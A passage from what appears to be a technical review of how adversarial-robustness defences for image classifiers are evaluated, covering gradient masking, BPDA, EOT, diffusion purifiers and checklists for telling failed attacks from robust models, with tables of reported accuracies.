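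| Closed-loop control of internal values | model | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raising the loss for all classes at once | input | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | input | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifying until two altered copies get the same label | input | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| One-step purifier trained with the classifier | input | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | input | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
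| Purifying by comparison with other pictures | input | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP, which adds noise and removes it | input | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.5% figure comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues; the original paper reported 50%. Four of the nine defences weakened an already robust model. ADP gained the most, but its 33.7% is well below what adversarial training achieves with a fraction of the computation per image.

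The anti-adversary defence could not have worked. It shifts the image to make the model more confident in its first prediction, which almost never changes the label but does change the scores, and this disrupts attacks that rely on those scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only labels, the model's accuracy was exactly the same with and without the defence.

Closed-loop control's designers had argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible, partly because the gradient of its internal optimisation is too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues instead took the gradient of only the final pass through the network, treating the corrections as constants. This rough approximation cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger variant of PGD lowered it to 5.6%. ADP's designers had used an approximation of the purifier's gradient even though the real gradient was available. Using the real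 one, averaged over 200 random draws per step, halved the reported accuracy.

No single attack was best against all nine, so the recommendations of Croce and colleagues are a list of things to try:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, and submit the perturbations that failed there as well.
2. Use black-box attacks, both with scores and with labels only, to check that the defence really beats the static model.
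3. Run strong gradient attacks on the full defence wherever possible.
4. Where gradients fail, try BPDA with several stand-ins, including one that uses the purifier's intermediate pictures.
5. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws, a technique called EOT, or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Write an attack for the particular defence. It should do more damage than attacks that ignore the defence.

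Two of the original evaluations failed the last check because their adaptive attacks were weaker than their non-adaptive ones, which should have raised doubts about the attacks.

### Diffusion-based purification

The most prominent purifiers of recent years use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure, published by Nie and others in 2022, first mixes the input x with random noise z,

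xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

and then has the diffusion model clean up the result, typically in a hundred steps, before an ordinary classifier labels it. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's small changes while leaving the object recognisable. A smaller α drowns more of the attack and also more of the picture.

Storing a hundred steps of a large network takes a lot of memory, so early evaluators approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened copy of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. GDMP, a purifier that steers the cleaned picture towards the input, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. AutoAttack was weaker against DiffPure, leaving its robust accuracy at 63.6%, compared with 46.8% under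 PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and gradients through the entire defence, or through the shortened copy if there isn't enough memory.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, managed the full gradient by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. They compared DiffPure's accuracy under successive attacks:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
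| The attack in the DiffPure paper | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim's | 51.1% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 45.8% |

The estimate had not quite settled, even though doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier full-gradient code they examined. For instance, rounding in some of it could make the gradient computation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. Fixing the errors lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy under one attack from 36.9% to 17.2%.

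These last two figures aren't comparable with the 45.8%, because they come from a different test. Most evaluations purify each attacked picture once. Kassis and colleagues purified it ten times and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten results was mislabelled. A picture that the system mislabels on 10% of draws would usually pass a single test, but it would pass ten independent tests only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. Ten tries is the right test if the attacker can resubmit, as a spammer can, but it is too strict if the attacker has only one attempt. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that single tests understate the risk from resubmission. A defender can also purify ten times and take the majority label, and DiffPure's accuracy under attack was then 39.5%.

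The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The attacker can therefore influence the output only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, and standard software doesn't compute gradients of gradients by default. The original evaluation had reported about 92% robustness. With the missing gradients included and 128 purifications per picture, 25.8% to 27.7% of pictures kept the right majority label, and 2.7% to 4.3% were labelled correctly after every purification.

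Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily remove. It left accuracy between 0% and 3.1%, even under majority voting. But this attack limits its changes by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of ε, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness at ε = 8/255.

It is still unclear why diffusion purifiers have the robustness that remains. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, purified pictures were farther from the clean originals than the attacked ones had been, which counts against the obvious explanation that purifiers move pictures back towards the originals. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points to private randomness instead, since the purifiers it tested lost most of their robustness only when the attacker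 knew every random value in advance. However, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that DiffPure kept 67% with a fixed seed, compared with 88% for the random version, and attributed most of the effect to denoising. The attack used there may have been too weak to show which explanation is right, since it left DiffPure at 88%.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

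A few newer defences have kept high accuracy under attacks designed for them. The strongest results come from purifiers that adjust the picture step by step until a diffusion model scores it as clean. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) do this with denoisers at several noise levels. One version, TARO-2, kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT at 8/255, but that attack approximated the gradient through the purifier. When they ran AutoAttack with the full gradient on 128 pictures, TARO-2 kept 71.1%. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.5%, and AAOpt, their 2025 method, kept 85.5%.

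These two figures, if right, are well above the 73.7% of the best static network on RobustBench. But with 128 images, chance alone can shift them by about six points either way. Lee and Kim's finding that AutoAttack is weak against purifiers also applies, so a test using PGD with the full gradient and hundreds of steps is still needed. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that attacks which differentiate the inner optimisation badly can severely inflate robustness results.

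*PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier and gives the attacker even the seed, so hidden random values can't explain the 66.2% accuracy it kept on average across three distance measures. But its white-box attacks rely on BPDA, and DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA but only 45.8% when the attack used the full gradient.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports a more modest result for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The defence edits the model when a built-in probe responds to an input. ImageNet accuracy was 39.6% under an attack that ignored the probe and 27.2% under one that also tried to stop the probe from responding, compared with 0.3% without the defence. Giving the probe ten times as much weight weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 34.7%. An evaluator who had tried only that setting would have overstated the defence's accuracy under attack by more than seven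 points.

In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) keep the model fixed and add fresh noise to every input. They freeze an adversarially trained network, insert small extra components and train only those components on noisy images under attack. At test time they also smooth the noisy image with a filter. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.0% to 76.1% under AutoAttack with EOT, while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%.

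The gradients for different noise draws are nearly at right angles to one another, so a change that hurts the model under one draw does little under the next. An attacker can average over K draws, but the mean squared error of the average falls only as V/K, where V is the variance of the gradient, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. Without the filter, accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws. With the noise switched off, the unfiltered network kept only 37.4% accuracy, less than the network it started from. The filtered version did better at every number of draws that Ye and colleagues tried, but when a gradient takes many draws to estimate, either there are few adversarial examples or the attack is failing to find them.

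## How gradient masking hides weaknesses

When a gradient attack finds no adversarial examples within the budget, either the model has none or its gradients don't lead the attack to the ones that exist. The second case is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence causes the masking.

A masked model and a robust one can get the same score under PGD but differ in how far an input is from the decision boundary, where the label changes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains that real robustness moves this boundary away from the input, whereas masking leaves it close and turns the gradient in another direction. Gomes followed the gradient away from each image and recorded the loss. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, and rose slowly in a robust one. In a masked network, it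 rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attack that took one large step in this direction ended at a point of low loss.

Masking also varies in degree. One of Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks was trained normally except for a cap on the size of the weight updates. Its accuracy was 93% on clean images, and at a budget of 8/255 it fell to 54% under a single gradient-sign step, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. PGD's many small steps overcame most of the masking, but an evaluator who stopped there would still have overestimated the network's robustness.

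### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong. The defence may contain a step that jumps, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or a calculation that goes wrong at the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A smooth calculation can also have slopes that point away from the adversarial examples.
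- Stochastic gradients depend on values that the defence draws at random for each input. Slopes computed for one draw may be of little use against the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long calculations, such as a purifier that passes a picture through a network many times. The slope of the whole calculation is the product of the slopes of its steps. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.8 each give about 0.0000000002, and a hundred with a slope of 1.25 give about five billion.

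### Rounding the inputs

A defender can shatter the gradient of the three-number classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 1), by rounding each number to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) still scores 1.1, but rounding removes small changes to it, so all three slopes are zero and PGD never changes the input.

Random starts hardly help, because the slopes are zero almost everywhere else too. PGD stays wherever it starts, so each run amounts to one random guess. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a guess has about a 1 in 346 chance of flipping the label. An evaluator who ran PGD from 20 random starts would fail to flip the label about 94% of the time.

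The adversarial example (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) still works. Its values are already multiples of 0.1, so rounding doesn't change them, and the score is still −0.1, which flips the label. The defence even makes the classifier easier to fool. A budget of 0.26 is now enough to flip the label, whereas the original classifier required more than 0.275. The attacker can submit (0.24, 0.46, 0.04), which the original classifier scores at 0.06 and labels correctly, but which the defence rounds to (0.2, 0.5, 0.0).

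Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences like this one. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the system. The forward pass calculates the output, and the backward pass works from the output back to the input, multiplying the slopes of the steps along the way. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the step that has no useful slope with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the obvious approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1 everywhere.

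With this stand-in, the slopes of the score are the weights again, (2, −1, 1). The attacker lowers the first and third numbers and raises the second, here by 0.07 at a time:

| Step | Attacker's input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.1 |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.27, 0.23) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.34, 0.16) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.7 |
| 3 | (0.29, 0.41, 0.09) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.3 |
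| 4 | (0.22, 0.48, 0.02) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) | −0.1 |

The second step doesn't lower the score at all, but the attack carries on in the same direction and reaches the next jump.

Many image defences have the same form. A preprocessor g cleans up the picture and a classifier f labels the result, with g(x) ≈ x. The attacker then uses the approximation

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the picture through g, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture and uses it to change the original. The real preprocessor has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack either failed completely or was many times less effective. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step is only approximate.

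*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes a real counterpart of the rounding example in heavily quantised networks, which store numbers at low precision so that they can run on small devices. Their rounding steps have zero slope almost everywhere, so the networks can look resistant to simple gradient attacks, but an attacker can build the adversarial example on a full-precision version and transfer it to the quantised one.

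BPDA works only if the stand-in resembles the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers and found that blurring filters and JPEG compression change clean pictures little, so the identity function is a fair stand-in for them. Diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably, which helps explain why BPDA did so little damage to DiffPure.

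### Averaging over random draws

Against a randomised defence, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over the draws. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, follows the gradient of that average. If the defence applies a transformation t drawn from a distribution T, then

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

where E is the average over T and the sum runs over k sampled transformations t₁ to tₖ. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw k transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each and take the mean.

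Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount on the other 40%. An attacker who looks at one draw changes the pixel in the wrong direction 40% of the time. Averaging over 100 draws reduces this to about 2%.

EOT defeated a defence by Xie and others that rescales each ImageNet picture to a random size and pads it to a fixed size at a random position. Xie and others had tested the defence by attacking a small set of fixed patterns of size and position. The model still correctly labelled 32.8% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. They rejected an attack on a wider choice of patterns as "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 patterns, but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model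 was wrong ten times out of ten.

Another randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode, so the defence had two kinds of obfuscated gradient.

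### Searching among inputs the defence leaves alone

Averaging doesn't help when the gradient vanishes inside a long loop, but an attacker may be able to avoid the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. For a purifier g, the attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then adjusts z instead of x. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

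For example, suppose a purifier repeatedly adjusts the three numbers until they add up to 1. The numbers in the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) already do. The attacker can write every candidate as (z₁, z₂, 1 − z₁ − z₂), which the purifier returns unchanged. The score is then 1 + z₁ − 2z₂, with slopes of 1 and −2, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the purifier's loop. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the attacker lowers z₁ to 0.1 and raises z₂ to 0.6. The resulting input, (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), scores −0.1, which flips the label.

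Defense-GAN works in a similar way on handwritten digits. It has a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures of digits. For each input, the defence searches for the closest picture the generator can produce and classifies that picture instead. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of changes to the input, they fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, which suggests the gradients were broken.

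Athalye and colleagues searched over z instead, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second is small when the classifier misclassifies it, and c sets the balance between them. The attack produced an adversarial example for every digit, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier. A Defense-GAN that worked as intended would have left these pictures unchanged and misclassified them.

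In practice, the defence's search is imperfect and changes even pictures that G produced, which was enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness seems to come from the flaw in the search rather than from the idea behind the defence.

### Nine defences from one conference

These attacks were part of a study of nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Eight proposed defences and one proposed a method of detecting adversarial examples. All nine argued that their methods resisted white-box attackers, but none proved it. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the methods relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the threat model each paper had chosen, they broke six of those seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

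| Defence | Kind of masking | Attack that worked best | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered and stochastic | BPDA with EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | EOT | 0% |
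| PixelDefend | vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | none found | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | iterative gradient attack | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the defences can't be ranked by the last column. Three of the papers (thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend) also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each method alone.

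PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack on the whole system because gradients would vanish as they passed through PixelDefend and the attack would take too much computation. An attack using BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

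Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours. The paper that proposed using it to detect adversarial examples also tested an adaptive attack, which never succeeded. The measure is differentiable, but its gradient shows only how to move relative to the current neighbours, and these change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and built adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

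The two claims that held up both came from forms of adversarial training. PGD-based training kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues noted that its designers had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that the group would recommend. Cascade adversarial training, which reuses adversarial examples from an earlier model, was much weaker, with a claimed accuracy of 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD-based training keeps more than 70%. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack, so this low figure was correct.

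### Thermometer encoding and training against a weak attack

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive of the nine defenses because its designers combined it with adversarial training, the only approach that was otherwise withstanding attacks. They theorized that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, and tried to break this linearity.

The encoding replaces each colour value x with a row of l zeros and ones. Entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With l = 10, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As x rises from 0.61 to 0.69, the row doesn't change. When x passes 0.7, the seventh entry jumps from 0 to 1. The network's gradient with respect to x is therefore zero almost everywhere, as in the rounding example.

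PGD did not work against the encoding, so the designers built their own attack, LS-PGA, to search over the encoded values. LS-PGA reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding to 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They then used seven steps of LS-PGA as the inner attack in adversarial training, and accuracy under LS-PGA rose to 80%. This looked like a large advance at the time, since adversarial training without the encoding kept only about 50%.

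In the designers' own results, adversarial examples built on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the new network's accuracy to 67% without using its weights. LS-PGA did less damage, which was a reason for doubt because it is a white-box attack and should have done more.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced each jump with a ramp that starts at the threshold and rises with x, so that every threshold below the current colour value contributes a slope. The results at 0.031 were:

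| Network | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The 30% is well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, so the encoding made the trained network less robust. LS-PGA missed many of the most damaging changes, so the network never trained on them. The designers then measured robustness with the same attack, which missed the same changes. The 80% accurately measured how well the network resisted LS-PGA, but it was a mistake to treat it as an estimate of robust accuracy.

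### Masking that training produces

In the cases so far, someone can point to the component that spoils the gradient. Training can have the same effect on a perfectly ordinary network. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens when the inner attack takes only one step. Training minimises the loss on the one-step example x₁, and there are two quite different ways for that loss to be low. Either no permitted change causes a high loss, or the single step is a poor guide to where the loss is high:

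L(f(x₁), y) ≪ max L(f(x′), y), the maximum running over all permitted x′

Nothing in the training favours the first solution over the second. An Inception v3 network for ImageNet, trained against one-step attacks, had ended up with the second. Tramèr and colleagues measured its error rate at a budget of 16/256 under several attacks:

| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
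| One step, transferred from another network | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The defended network appeared almost immune to the first gradient attack. But a one-step attack computed on a different network did more damage, and a random step followed by a gradient step did more than two gradient steps. The loss surface was so sharply curved near the original image that the network's own gradient was a worse guide there than a random direction. The surface wasn't flat, since the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

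Training on one-step examples had made the attack itself weaker. Examples built on the network trained this way caused a 31.1% error rate on an Inception v4 network, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had merely memorised what one-step examples look like, examples built on it should have fooled other networks as well as before.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't influence. This reduced the masking and lowered the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the networks remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

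Gomes found even more extreme cases on CIFAR-10. A network trained on one-step examples at 16/255 had 71% clean accuracy. The attack used in its training raised that to 88.5%, while PGD reduced it to 0%. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. Two networks trained on one-step examples at 8/255 had 33.5% and 73% accuracy under the one-step attack, but under PGD the first kept 27.5% and the second fell to 0%.

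A many-step inner attack reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, runs PGD to find changes that move the network's output as far as possible from its output on the clean picture, and then trains the network to bring the two outputs together. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed:

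| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

A researcher who used PGD to choose between these two networks would pick the one that is half as robust. Most of the extra damage came from Square Attack, a part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. At these settings, seven out of ten runs were unstable. Doubling either the batch size (the number of images per training step) or the weight of the robustness term reduced that to none. With the lowest weight tested, all ten runs were unstable whatever the batch size. Some networks recovered on their own later in training.

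Masking can also appear when nobody is trying to make the model robust. Differentially private training limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the weight updates, so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. Earlier work had suggested that some private networks were more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attributed this apparent robustness to masking at certain settings. On one digit classifier trained with a lot of noise, PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate, even at the large perturbation budget of 0.3. A second network design did not show this plateau.

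The most striking example has no rounding, no randomness and no long loop. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for one pass over the data at most and with tiny weight updates. The denoiser is smooth throughout and includes a shortcut connection, a feature that normally helps gradients pass through a network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination had these accuracies:

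| Attack | One network | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| BPDA | 0% | 3% |

BPDA worked because the denoiser barely changes the picture, so the attacker could leave it out of the gradient calculation. Square Attack exposed the single network's weakness, but it mostly failed once the system picked one of three such networks at random for each query. When Boytsov and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers in such a random mixture, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 90.8%. That is 17 points above the best network on RobustBench, which doesn't accept randomised models. Adversarial examples transferred from the classifiers without their denoisers reduced the mixture's accuracy to 18.2%. It is unclear why so little training masks the gradient so thoroughly.

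### Cases since 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence published in 2024, attracted attention because it seemed to avoid adversarial training altogether. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of one network and combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers also altered a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, and found that the result had cat-like features. Robust models often produce such recognisable images, and the result suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

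Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested it on 100 pictures from each dataset at 8/255, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
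| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence masked its gradients in two ways. Its random noise made the loss surface extremely spiky, which expectation over transformation (EOT), or averaging gradients over many random draws, partly smoothed out. The second source of masking was CrossMax, which subtracts the highest score in each layer, then the highest score for each class, and returns the third-highest of the resulting scores for each class. The scores that determine its output can switch abruptly as the image changes, which is probably why its gradients are a poor guide for building an attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while building their attack, then submitted the resulting images to the real defence. All their techniques were already known. The cat-like features were real, but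 they were weak evidence of robustness.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack had a serious error that exaggerated the defence's weakness. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but they now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

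Incorrect gradients also inflated the reported accuracy of diffusion purifiers under attack. To separate this effect from that of testing each picture only once, Kassis and colleagues kept the single test and corrected only the gradient code. With only ten attack steps, they measured DiffPure's accuracy at 48.1%, compared with the 62.1% that an earlier evaluation had reported.

Gradient masking also occurs outside deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested kernel classifiers, which label an input by its similarity to training examples. It compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs alone, and found masking in one type of model. It concludes that the other models have no masking, because PGD beat SPSA on them. I think that conclusion is too strong, since SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples to estimate each gradient, and a weak second attack can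 easily miss the same weaknesses as the first.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradient masking in networks with no defence. They trained standard classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, and considered an attacker at the printing company who adds faint marks to make an empty bubble count as a vote. PGD and two similar attacks failed against all three convolutional networks they tested. The networks kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit, although no classifier can really withstand such an attack.

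The cause was rounding. When a network is very confident, the probability of the correct class can be so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 20 between the two classes' scores is enough. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the scores, whose gradient doesn't vanish in this way, and the attacks worked. Printing and scanning removed much of the effect, but some altered ballots still fooled some models often enough to change the outcome of a close race.

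## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD failed on the ballot classifiers even with no limit on how much it could change the input, a clue that the attack was at fault. Athalye and colleagues list five such clues, which evaluators often use as a checklist for gradient masking.

### Five warning signs

Each sign is a result that a sound attack would not produce.

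1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack could take the same large step and stop there, so with sensible settings it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can also use every black-box attack, so this order should never occur. An evaluator who sees it has picked a white-box attack that misses something, usually because it depends on gradients and the black-box attack doesn't.
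3. Attacks with an unlimited budget don't reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture. Gomes suggests turning every pixel mid-grey. The model gives every grey picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes this leaves at most 10% accuracy. For the remaining pictures, the attacker can submit anything that the model assigns to another class.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. The rounding defence in the previous section would show this sign at once. On real images the check is weaker. If adversarial examples fill one part in a million of the permitted region, 100,000 draws miss them about 90% of the time.
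5. A larger budget doesn't bring more success. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the highest loss within reach can't fall as the budget grows. The success rate should rise clearly until it reaches 100%. On one ballot classifier, Mahmood and colleagues saw it go down as well as up.

Gomes measured the accuracy of several published defences for CIFAR-10. Two showed warning signs, and the table compares them with one that didn't:

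| Defence | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.5% | 34.5% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

When the budget doubled, the first defence lost 26 points, while Feature Scatter lost only 6 and Adversarial Interpolation 3.5. AutoAttack showed that these two were less robust than the first defence, although they had looked more robust under PGD.

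### Why the signs cannot clear a defence

An evaluator who sees one of these signs knows that the attack missed an adversarial example that another search found or that must exist, but an evaluator who sees none knows only that several searches gave results in a plausible order. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used the list to argue that a defence's robustness did not come from masking.

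Their counterexample is a defence that Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, had reported as robust to white-box, transfer and query attacks. It adds fresh random noise to the network's weights every time the network runs:

w̃ = w + α · η

Here w is a weight and η is a random number from a bell curve with the same spread as the weights in that layer. The factor α sets the strength of the noise, and the network learns α during adversarial training. The designers can also add the noise to the layers' outputs.

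Popovic and colleagues trained a network with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255. They then attacked the noisy version both with ordinary gradients and with gradients averaged over 25 draws of the noise (EOT):

| Attack | Without noise | With noise | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.0% | – |
| One step | 61.7% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
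| PGD, 10 steps | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten points of accuracy under PGD, but when the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the network without noise. The same happened in all 16 tested combinations of network, budget and type of noise.

The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakens gradient attacks without disabling them. PGD still beat the one-step attack, so the two attacks ranked as expected even though both results were too high. Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes all five checks, and they report no such checks on their own ImageNet networks, which leaves a small gap in the counterexample. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that even then it may not catch everything.

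### Measuring masking directly

Gomes considers the checklist crude, because most of its answers are yes or no and black-box attacks need a lot of computation. Gomes instead tried several numerical measures of masking, including the size of the gradient and how far the network departs from a straight-line approximation. The two best measures compare directions. The first is the cosine similarity between the change made by a single gradient step and the change made by ten steps of PGD, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The second compares PGD's change after each step with its change after the next. Both numbers should be high if the gradient at the original picture is a good guide.

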